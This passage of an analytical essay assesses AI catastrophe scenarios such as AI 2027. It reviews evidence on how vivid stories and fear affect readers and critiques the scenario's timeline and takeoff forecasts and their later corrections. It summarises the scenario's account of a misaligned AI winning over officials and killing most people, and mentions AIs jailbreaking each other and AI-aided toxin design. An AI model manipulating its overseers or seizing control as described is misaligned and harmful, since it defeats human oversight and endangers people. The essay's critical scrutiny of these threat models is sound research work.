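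Listing specific ways people could survive makes it harder to treat survival as one vague alternative to a vivid disaster. Redelmeier and colleagues found some evidence that such a list helps. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Doctors who saw two diagnoses and "none of the above" gave "none of the above" 50%. Those who saw three more diagnoses gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, and their estimate for gastroenteritis, one of the original two, was 16% instead of 31%. The doctors knew that their answers had to add up to 100%. Without that rule, a reader of ten good stories may find all ten fairly likely, as Tetlock's experts did.

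Counting the stories doesn't give a probability either. CFG left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That is a sensible way to choose stories, but anyone who judged the risk by how many endings involve misuse would overestimate it.

Authors can counter the effect of added detail by giving a probability at each major branch. In *AI 2027*, the obvious places are the committee's vote and Consensus-1's decision about what to do with people. If the story had included Lifland's estimate for the second, readers would have known that Lifland, one of its authors, thought the AI would probably leave some people alive.

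It may help to give these probabilities as numbers of cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% wrongly gave the second group the higher figure. Among students asked instead how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% made this error, and this fell to 11% among those who also estimated how many of the men were over 55. So "five futures in 1,000" is probably a better way to state the invented weapon's probability than "0.5%".

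Assigning probabilities to branches can also lead back to the multiple-stage fallacy. Authors can check for this by estimating the probability of the final outcome directly, before multiplying anything. If they think there is a 30% chance of catastrophe but their branches multiply to 2%, they have either left out some routes or chosen at least one bad number. They also don't need probabilities for plot details that shouldn't affect anyone's view of AI risk, such as whether the vote was 6–4 or 7–3.

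For details like that, a plain label is enough. It lets critics see which parts the authors would happily change, and makes it harder for the authors to pretend afterwards that a lucky guess was a prediction. It probably does less to change readers' intuitions, given that Carroll's students knew they were only imagining the election result. The label would be more useful with a probability beside it. Next to the spray, the authors could say how likely they think it is that an AI in control would kill most people by any means, and that they chose the spray as an example.

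## What does vivid depiction do to an audience?

A scenario can affect its readers without changing how likely they think its ending is. It may frighten them, make a distant danger feel like their own problem, or leave them thinking that nobody can do anything about the danger. Communication researchers have studied two mechanisms that could produce these effects: absorption in a story, and fear.

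Psychologists call absorption in a story "narrative transportation". An absorbed reader pictures the events and wants to know what happens next, which leaves her less inclined to argue. She might dispute the claim that officials would keep trusting a misaligned AI if she read it in an essay, but let it pass in *AI 2027* because she is waiting to find out how the committee votes.

The average effect of a story is modest. Braddock and Dillard pooled the results of dozens of experiments in 2016 and found a correlation of 0.19 between exposure to a story and attitudes that agreed with it. This means the typical person who got the story agreed with it more strongly than roughly 65% of the people who didn't. The correlations for beliefs and intentions were both 0.17. These figures compare a story with no story, so they don't show that a story persuades people better than a good argument.

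A fear appeal is a message that tries to change what people do by frightening them, such as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. In 2015, Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples totalling over 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages had an effect of 0.29 standard deviations compared with milder messages or none, which puts the typical recipient ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was about 0.43 when the message also told people they could do something about the danger, and about 0.21 when it didn't.

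The usual explanation is that a frightened person can reduce either the danger or the fear. If she can't see how to reduce the danger, she can still reduce the fear by not thinking about it or by deciding that the message was exaggerated. A smoker can reduce the danger by quitting, but almost nobody who reads the race ending of AI 2027 will ever sit on a committee like OpenBrain's. The results from health campaigns may therefore overstate the effect of a frightening AI scenario, at least on the general public.

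### A nuclear war on television

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the United States. The makers filmed much of it in Lawrence, Kansas, with thousands of residents as extras, because they wanted to show what a war would do to ordinary people. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, almost all the main characters are dead or dying by the end.

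Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, puts the film's audience at about 100 million. It was on in 46% of all homes with a television, and in 62% of homes where the television was on. It is hard to think of a better natural test of vividness, since well over a third of the country saw the same depiction of mass death on the same evening.

*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports telephone surveys of random samples of Americans before and after the broadcast of *The Day After*. The researchers also looked for changes in behaviour, including how many people contacted Congress, the White House, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The film barely changed general opinion about weapons or nuclear war, and it didn't start a new antinuclear movement. The one surprise was a rise in support for President Reagan, whose White House had worried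 about the broadcast. Apparently, a horrifying film about nuclear war can lead viewers to support the leader who controls the weapons.

Feelings changed more than opinions about policy did. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film *The Day After* and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, and fewer wanted to. They also had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent one. Even so, they were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

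Many of these changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the considerable controversy around the film. The National Education Association issued its first ever advisory to parents, according to a master's thesis by Powell. But other news could have had the same effect. Three days after the broadcast, the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva, which gave people another reason to be pessimistic about nuclear war. Powell also notes that Americans' expectation of a nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film came out.

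Lowry, in *How 'The Day After' brought Americans together*, credits the film with far more, writing that it "almost surely" helped to hasten the end of the Cold War. If it did, the effect probably came through Reagan, who saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". A survey of the public can't test for an effect on one viewer. A story can influence someone powerful without moving public opinion, but Reagan's diary entry doesn't show that the film changed his policy.

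### Experiments on AI risk

Some critics say AI doom stories distract people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI.

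The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of one. They did not make people less worried about present problems, which remained the greater concern. This is good evidence against the complaint that catastrophic scenarios draw people's worry away from present problems, because the samples were large and the groups saw different material. It is weaker evidence about whether these scenarios crowd out present problems in newspapers and legislatures, which have a limited number of pages and hearings. Reading a headline is also much less exposure to catastrophe than reading a long story in which almost everyone dies.

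In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) studied the effect of more exposure on a much smaller group. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about the case he and Yudkowsky make in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed an anonymous survey both before and after. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies went largely unimpeded.

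The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, much less than the 20 points suggested by the median, which moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Answers changed most among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 9 of whom raised their answer and none of whom lowered it. Of the 10 people who called themselves experts, 2 lowered their answer and the rest kept it the same.

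The survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the event from the effect of sitting in a room full of worried people and answering the same question twice. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with "Everyone Dies" in the title. Before the talk, their median was already about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question, which didn't assume that companies go unimpeded. Kestin and Soares acknowledge these limits, including possible social pressure, but interpret the audience's rising confidence as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. An hour with a persuasive speaker can make people surer of a conclusion whether or not it is correct, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the paper.

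Experts were harder to move in the study that came closest to testing a vivid scenario. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. He randomly gave each of them one of four readings:

- an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the difficulty of aligning AI
- an essay by Bill Joy about the dangers of new technology in general
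- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, chosen for its vivid and emotional picture of the near future
- a magazine article about AI that didn't mention human-level AI or extinction, as a baseline

Participants rated nine statements before and after the readings, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They became slightly more concerned, but the effect was not statistically significant, and the vivid scenario did no better than the magazine article. Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. When Field asked what was wrong with the readings, one expert complained of "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

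Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed any effect that wasn't large. The result makes it less likely that a few vivid pages will transform the views of someone who has worked in the field for years, but it doesn't show that vividness has no effect on experts.

Changing someone's estimate of a risk is also different from getting her to sign a petition. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the messages and asked for the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had moderate scores, and those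 about existential risk came last overall. (Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth out of six.)

The authors work in advocacy and campaigning, at the campaign agency Blue State, the Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to mobilise the public over AI. They have good reasons to want to know which messages work, and also a professional interest in concluding that message testing matters.

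A larger problem is that this method can only rank messages, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 had made people more likely to act. Nobody counted petitions or letters to politicians, and the extinction message was a single sentence, not a scenario. The result still gives some reason to doubt that the threat of death will mobilise people by itself. Weapons may have scored better because a specific threat works better than extinction in general, though the messages differed in other ways too.

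Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the low score: people avoid reminders of death, they have poor intuitions about exponential growth, and nothing in their own lives resembles an AI takeover. Trippenbach's team thinks the poor intuitions about growth make *AI 2027* feel unrealistic to the public. All three explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them. The claim about death also fits poorly with the research on fear appeals, since Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which frightening messages backfired.

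They also say that *The Day After* succeeded in moving the public. They explain this apparent exception by the fact that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. But surveys from 1983 show that the film had much less effect than this explanation assumes. Most people's views on policy didn't change, even though the images were familiar and the danger had already killed people.

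### Making the story about the reader

If AI catastrophe feels remote, writers could try to make it feel closer. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people write a story about their own lives after some event. The system asks about their circumstances, writes an opening and suggests phrases as they continue the story. The researchers tested it on two subjects unrelated to AI risk. In one experiment, 1,007 people imagined waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the other, 894 people imagined a cyberattack on satellites.

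Other participants either read an expert's story on the same subject or used the system to write about an unrelated topic, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much further the personal story moved people.

| Subject | Compared with | How close the risk felt | Support for policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Reading an expert's story | +0.36 | +0.16 |
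| Science funding | Writing about something irrelevant | +0.80 | +0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellite attack | Reading an expert's story | +0.38 | +0.54 |
| Satellite attack | Writing about something irrelevant | +0.90 | +0.67 |

The personal story made both risks feel closer, almost equally, but it changed attitudes about satellites much more than attitudes about science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people already had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. They didn't vary how settled people's opinions were, so this remains a guess. If it is right, AI scenarios had their best chance of changing minds while few people had thought about the subject, and they will have less influence as AI risk becomes an ordinary political argument. The Harvard survey fits this, since people new to the subject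 changed their views most.

The same details that helped some people imagine the event gave others a reason to reject the story. The 14-month wait was the second most common reason participants gave both for the science story working and for it failing. In the satellite experiment, 29 of the 78 substantive complaints were about plausibility, and one person called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Attitudes still moved more in that experiment, so a story can change attitudes despite a fair amount of disbelief. The chemical spray probably has a similar effect, helping some readers picture the danger while leading others to stop reading.

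Making a risk feel closer doesn't always increase support for action. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) presented American parents with two possible futures for the climate in 2050, one good and one bad. Some parents read a factual report, while others read AI-written letters from a stranger living in 2050 or from their own child as an adult. Both kinds of letter increased empathy with people living in 2050, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on whether parents gave a 50-cent bonus to charity. Letters from the parents' own children did no better than letters from strangers.

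The letters also seemed to make parents rate the good future as less likely, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for the stranger's letters and 0.30 for the child's. The researchers tested for this only after the main results showed no clear effect, so another experiment needs to confirm it. They also counted only the 1,654 parents who had clicked through both futures, which left 659 in the report group and 480 in the group with letters from their own child. The groups may therefore have differed in more than what they read.

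*AI 2027* also offers a good ending and a bad one, so a reader who compares them might conclude that survival requires an implausible amount of luck.

### How people read *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* reached far more people than most writing on AI risk. Eli Lifland told AXRP that the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and mostly positive, even from some people who disagreed with it. US Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. Lifland thinks that the danger "feels more pressing or real" in a scenario than in an abstract argument, and that people are more likely to read a story to the end. Both claims are probably true, but nobody tested them by giving a comparable group of readers the same argument without the story.

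Lifland said the title of AI 2027 contributed to many people focusing on when AGI would arrive, more than the team had anticipated. He thought this was partly good, since many readers came to believe that AGI could happen quickly, as the team intended. But some readers fixed on 2027 exactly, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median forecast.

Explanatory labels didn't always help either. When the team later published a forecasting model, its front page showed Lifland's numbers. A label beside the graphs gave Lifland's name, but journalists still attributed the numbers to Daniel Kokotajlo. The team decided to display Kokotajlo's numbers instead. Labelling the spray as an example might therefore not do much good.

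Some readers also took the ending as a plain prediction. In July 2025, Cityview, a newspaper in Des Moines, Iowa, ran a column headlined *We will all be dead by 2030*, and the rest of the headline attributed this to a "credentialed forecast". The columnist quotes the full description of the killing, from the biological weapons to the drones. He calls this the grimmer scenario and summarises the other ending further down. But the headline states the prediction without conditions, and with far more confidence than Lifland has.

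The column leaves out most of the steps between the development of a clever AI and the deaths of humans. It mentions neither Agent-4 nor the committee vote, so a reader would learn how the AI kills people but not why anyone let it get into a position to do so. One column can't show how most people understood the scenario, but it does show how easily a writer can repeat the ending without the argument that is supposed to support it.

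Lifland was also disappointed that readers didn't produce more good alternative scenarios or more work that built on *AI 2027*. He still thinks that people who come to AI safety through the scenario probably have a clearer idea of the threat than people who come by other routes. This is plausible, but he is judging the effect of his own work, and people who decide to work on AI safety aren't typical readers.

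### Is the vividness worth it?

The main argument for vivid stories is that people struggle to think about a danger they can't picture. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and found that Americans mostly imagined nuclear war in the abstract, talking about total destruction and "nobody left" more than about particular people or injuries. If people are vague about a weapon that has already destroyed two cities, they will probably be vaguer about AI. The experiments on science funding and satellites show that a story can make a risk feel closer. But none of the experiments above compared a full AI catastrophe scenario with a plain argument for the same conclusion, so the benefit for AI is still an assumption.

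Critics worry that such stories make people give up. Fiske describes a public that expected to die in a nuclear war but seldom worried about it. The share of Americans who rated their own chances of survival as poor rose from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% in the early 1980s. Most supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons but did nothing about it, not even sign a petition, and they had little sense that their actions would matter. Their inaction isn't necessarily a sign of despair, because most people do very little about any political issue.

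The evidence on fatalism is mixed. After *The Day After*, people felt less able to prevent a war but were more willing to try. The climate letters may have made success look less likely, but they didn't reduce support for policy. None of these studies measured whether readers of AI scenarios felt helpless afterwards. Even so, the research on fear suggests that giving readers something to do is a sensible precaution. The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes many actions for governments but gives most readers little to do beyond asking their government to take them.

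Another worry is that people will stop listening if the predicted dates pass without a catastrophe. This is reasonable, because readers fixate on the year. But in all the AI studies, people gave their views in the same sitting or on the same evening, so the studies can't show what happens to trust years later. To find out, someone would have to question the same readers before and after a date that mattered to them.

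Vivid endings may also draw attention to the weapon and away from its causes. The closest evidence is from the science-funding experiment, where about 13% of the substantive complaints were that people had concentrated on their own medical problem and lost sight of the policy. The Iowa column is an example of the same thing, but one example can't show how common the effect is. Researchers could easily test this by giving people the race ending, waiting a week, and asking them what went wrong in the story and what a government should have done about it. If most of them mentioned the spray and proposed better defences against biological weapons, the worry would be justified.

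## Do the scenarios assume jumps in capability that have not been shown?

In *AI 2027*, AI systems go from superhuman coding in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. Nobody has seen AI improve that quickly, and without this jump the scenario would not have the AIs that win over the government (Agent-5) and run the robots (Consensus-1). *AI 2027* does offer a calculation for the jump, whereas the dangerous AI in Gwern's scenario appears by accident.

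The calculation uses a timelines model, which estimates when AI will automate coding, and a takeoff model, which estimates how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. An error in the timelines model could shift the date of the catastrophe by years without making the jump in capability any less sudden.

### A century of research in nine months

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) splits the jump from a superhuman coder to superintelligence into three stages. A superhuman coder matches the company's best engineer at any coding task in AI research and works 30 times faster, and the company can afford to run 30 of them for every human researcher it employs. A superhuman researcher can also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between a superintelligent researcher and the company's best human researcher is twice the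 gap between that person and the median one. A superintelligence has a similar lead at every cognitive task.

Here are their estimates for each stage:

| Stage | Years people would need (80% range) | Speed-up, from start to end of stage | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of none | 5 to 25 times | 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 times | 4 months |
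| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 times | 2 months |

The middle estimates add up to about 118 years of human research. The forecast's median is that AI would complete it in about a year. The 80% range runs from three months to more than 70 years, partly because Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed no growth in the computing power used for training.

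Speeding up research only makes the same progress arrive sooner. *AI 2027* gives the example of a training cost that normally halves every year. If AI made research 100 times faster, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five or ten times before researchers ran out of improvements. So the forecast depends on a century's worth of progress being available, as well as on an AI fast enough to make it.

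### How sensitive is the answer?

Suppose people would need 20 years to complete a stage, and AI makes the work 50 times faster throughout. The stage then takes 0.4 years, or about five months. If people would need 60 years and the speed-up is 25, it takes 2.4 years. If they would need 10 years and the speed-up is 100, it takes about five weeks. These numbers are invented, and in the real model the speed-up grows during the stage. Neither input differs from its value in the first example by more than a factor of three, but the longest answer is 24 times the shortest.

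The real inputs are at least that uncertain. To get the 19 years for the middle stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that an AI as good as the company's median researcher would take a total of 10 years of research at the 2025 rate, and that a superhuman researcher would take 5 more. That makes 15 years, or 1.5 times as much research. The next stage is by definition twice as big a jump, so they multiplied by 1.5 twice. This gives 15 × 1.5² = 33.75 years in total, about 19 more than before. If the earlier gap takes 10 years instead of 5, the factor is 2 and the next stage takes 20 × 2² − 20 = 60 years, more than three times as long.

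The speed-ups also rest on thin evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland based their figure of 25 for a superhuman researcher on an estimate for human researchers who think 30 times faster. These researchers would have only a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median answer that they would work at 60% of their normal speed with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for the leading companies, which depend more on computing power, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power.

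That turns a speed-up of 30 into about 7. They then multiplied by 3 for having many more researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best. The 2.5 came from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Finally, they roughly halved the result because copies of one AI would share blind spots, and got 26. A different method gave 417, which felt too high to them. A third, based on interviews with five people from leading AI companies, gave 24.

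The similarity of the two answers is less reassuring than it looks, because both include the same factor of 2.5 and rely on a few people imagining a workplace that doesn't exist. I don't know of any better data the forecasters could have used, and apparently they didn't either. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### Would something hold the AI back?

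In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander describes two kinds of bottleneck that sceptics expect. Some, such as a shortage of computing power, would slow AI progress itself. Others, such as regulations and the time it takes to build a factory, would stop AI from changing the economy quickly. Whether the jump to superintelligence happens depends mostly on the first kind.

The takeoff model includes some of these bottlenecks. It assumes that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster but research only about 5 times faster, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Some critics argue that if a task AI can't speed up takes 10% of researchers' time, research can never go more than 10 times faster.

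Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this overlooks the quality of the experiments. An AI that couldn't run experiments any faster might still learn ten times as much by choosing better ones. This is a good answer to the claim that arithmetic alone sets a limit of 10, but it doesn't show how much better the choices could get. Kokotajlo and Lifland think there is enormous room for improvement, because their survey found a large gap between median and top researchers and they see no sign that the best humans are near a limit.

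The most important disagreement is about diminishing returns. If doubling total research effort more than doubles AI's research ability, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and progress accelerates by itself. If ability less than doubles, progress slows down. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median implies that each doubling of effort produces about four doublings of ability. They report that Tom Davidson, whose earlier model influenced theirs, guessed two in 2022 and had since lowered his estimate to 1.2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, of the research group Epoch, think the number is probably near or below one. An estimate of 1.2 is close enough to one that a fairly small error could reverse the prediction of an intelligence explosion.

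They think their figure is higher because Davidson mainly measured the fall in resources needed to reproduce an old AI's performance. This misses abilities that an older method could never have reached with any amount of resources. They point out that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still not match the best computer programs. The example shows that such abilities exist, but not how often AI research will find them, and the model's results depend on that frequency.

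### When does the jump start?

The timelines model has had the closest scrutiny. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) bases it on time horizons, which METR measures by giving AI systems tasks and timing skilled people on the same tasks. The forecast starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that it succeeded, on average, at 80% of the tasks that take skilled people 15 minutes.

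METR found that horizons doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but every 3.5 months from 2024 onwards. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 4.5 months as a compromise. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay the same, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that doublings would get slower. Jurkovic's figures were similar.

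The choice of curve matters enormously, but not at first. This is what the two main curves predict from their middle values, leaving out any extra speed-up from AI doing research:

| Time after March 2025 | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 2 years | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 3 years | 64 hours | about 5 working years |
| 3 years 9 months | 256 hours | infinite |

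In June 2025, titotal, the physicist who had investigated the nanotechnology scenarios, published a critique of this model. One objection was that the second curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the starting horizon. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. A starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds would give the same date as one of 15 minutes.

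The forecasters' disagreement about the time horizon a superhuman coder needs also has surprisingly little effect on the dates this curve predicts. Jurkovic thought the horizon had to be 1.5 months, while Lifland thought it had to be 10 years. If the doubling time stayed constant, their dates would be more than two years apart. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, they would be about eight months apart. The predicted dates therefore depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

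titotal also complained that data had little influence on the team's second, preferred model. That model begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and asks when AI will match the best humans on it. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to past scores, which pointed to 2026, but their simulation used dates that each forecaster had chosen. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

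The first model also did not describe the past well. When run backwards, it implied that research with AI assistance had once been slower than research without it. titotal also showed that many different curves fit METR's few data points and predict very different futures.

### What did the authors concede?

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, from December 2025, acknowledged several mistakes. The backwards result came from a bug that had AI making research 3.06 times as fast at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, when Lifland had meant it to be 1.87 times. Fixing this bug alone delayed the median date by nine months. With all the corrections suggested by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few of the team's own, Lifland's median in the time-horizon model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027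 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

They also apologised for a graph on the *AI 2027* website that showed horizons rising steeply. Alexander and Kokotajlo had cited new results that fell on its curve as modest support for the scenario, but the curve didn't come from the model and also had a bug. In their defence, they noted that the model's actual central path was lower in 2025, so the same results would have looked even better beside it. They largely agreed that the RE-Bench step had no purpose, and dropped it.

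They did not give up on faster-than-exponential growth. Lifland now thought he should have given it more than 45%. His main argument was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because METR defines the horizon by what people can do. If such an AI is possible, the curve has to go to infinity at some point. He answered the nanosecond objection by saying that an AI with a much shorter horizon would also start with a longer doubling time, which would shift the whole curve to the right.

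Both answers make sense, but we can't tell from either when the curve turns upwards, and a scenario that gives dates depends on that timing. Lifland's intuition is that the effect becomes substantial somewhere between tasks of a few weeks and tasks of a few months. When he wrote down his estimates without looking at what they implied, they suggested that his curve was too steep at short horizons compared with long ones.

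The team defended modelling by saying that people have to make decisions that depend on when AGI arrives, such as whether to go to law school, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". I find this persuasive as a general case for modelling. But the median moved by more than two years because people corrected the code and its assumptions, not because AI had done anything unexpected. Readers who saw only the original graphs couldn't have known how much such corrections could change the forecast.

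AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both models that month. Its forecast for the full automation of coding was about three to five years later than the old model's, largely because its estimate of how much AI would help before that point was lower. The delay undermines the date in the story's title more than it undermines the jump in capability. If coding is automated in 2031 and superintelligence follows within a year, people have four more years to prepare, but the rest of the race ending can still happen.

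### Is it fiction, or is it too slow?

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Gary Marcus calls AI 2027 a work of fiction "crafted to look like science". His best argument is that each system from Agent-1 to Agent-5 is more impressive than the last, but the story never really explains how anyone builds them. For example, Agent-2 learns continuously, which would mean solving an old and difficult problem, and Agent-3 depends on a breakthrough that lets it think in something richer than text.

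He exempts the appendix on superhuman coding, which he calls thoughtful and interesting, though he thinks it shows only that superhuman coding could happen in 2027. His criticism of the later steps is partly unfair, since anyone who could explain exactly how to build Agent-4 could build it, and forecasters often extend a trend without knowing which inventions will sustain it. But that defence doesn't cover systems that don't exist, because they have no trend to extend.

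Marcus also doubts that training on AI-generated data will work outside a few subjects. A computer can generate millions of mathematics problems and check the answers, and it can test whether code runs, but nobody can check an answer about what would happen in a drone war between India and Pakistan. This doubt applies to the last stage of the takeoff forecast, in which an AI that is brilliant at AI research becomes brilliant at everything else.

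In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly because people and organisations take time to adopt new technology. This is a strong objection to a robot economy that takes off in two years. It is a weaker objection to the jump to superintelligence, because in the scenarios that jump happens inside one company, which builds AI for its own researchers and can start using it the same day.

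Others think the story is roughly right or too optimistic. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a researcher writing personally, not for the institute, calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". The researcher thinks people will most likely lose control in 2028 instead of 2027, because AI companies will run into bottlenecks sooner. For example, combining the work of huge numbers of AI workers might take more and more computing power, and some of the AIs might start jailbreaking each other.

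Like Lifland, MIRI's reviewer thinks the scenario contains too few surprises. A war over Taiwan or a strict new law could delay AI by more than a lucky breakthrough could speed it up, so the reviewer's median estimate is around 2030 or 2031, later than the story's date. This is a good reason to expect delays, even for someone who accepts every mechanism in the plot. The reviewer's agreement about the ending is weaker evidence, because the reviewer already expected most people to die.

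### What can anyone measure in late 2026?

Time horizons have kept growing quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although a correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. That is faster than the 4.5 months in the original forecast. (METR's figure is for a 50% success rate, so nobody should compare its horizons directly with those in the table above.)

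But METR is running out of tasks long enough to measure the strongest models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models have reached that level. The steady and accelerating curves are almost the same after a year but differ nearly fourfold after two, so to tell which is right, METR needs tasks that take people weeks.

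Most of the direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from AI companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its AI, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration.

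These two findings are compatible. Suppose a company's AI takes over 26% of the work and does it instantly, while everything else takes as long as before. The company would finish in 74% of the time, so it would be only about 1.35 times as fast. As Kokotajlo and Lifland would point out, AI could also improve the other 74% by choosing better experiments. Either way, the takeoff model depends on faster research, and the share of work that AI leads can rise steeply before research gets much faster.

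The first part of the jump extends a measured and quite strong trend. The length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete has been growing at an increasing rate. How long those tasks must be before AI can replace every coder is a judgement, and Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates differed by a factor of about 80. The fivefold speed-up from automated coding is also a judgement, but companies could check it within months of having such a system.

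The later stages have no trend to extrapolate, because there are no superhuman researchers whose progress we could plot. The 250-fold and 2,000-fold speed-ups come from multiplying estimates about human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that going from AI research to every other cognitive task is about half as hard as the previous jump because they think many of the skills will transfer, and Agent-5's skill at office politics depends on that guess.

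## Could a highly capable AI kill nearly everyone, and would it?

A superintelligence could arrive on the schedule in *AI 2027* and still leave everyone alive, because it couldn't kill them or because it didn't want to. Stories about mass death tend not to separate the claim that an AI could kill nearly everyone from the claim that it would. They also gain some credibility from a third claim, that AI will help people kill each other, which is the easiest of the three to test.

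Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, an AI could be capable of killing everyone without wanting to, or want to without having the means.

### How much does AI help people who want to kill?

Both sides of the argument about misuse cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. It had thousands of followers, including trained scientists, and by common estimates hundreds of millions of dollars. Its two main chemical attacks, in 1994 and 1995, killed about 20 people, a toll consistent with either side's view. Sceptics conclude that mass killing is hard even with money and expertise, so a chatbot won't make much difference. People who are more worried reply that rich groups do sometimes want to kill a great many people, and that better advice might have let this one succeed.

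Writers also often cite "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" (2022), in which Urbina and colleagues took a program that normally helps design drugs and avoids toxic molecules, and set it to look for toxic ones instead. In under six hours it suggested about 40,000, including some known chemical weapons. This showed that software for medicine can quickly produce a list of candidate poisons. It didn't show that anyone could make them, or even that the new ones were poisonous, because the program only predicted toxicity and the team didn't make any of the molecules. Governments have had chemicals deadly enough for war for over a century, so a longer list doesn't help an attacker much.

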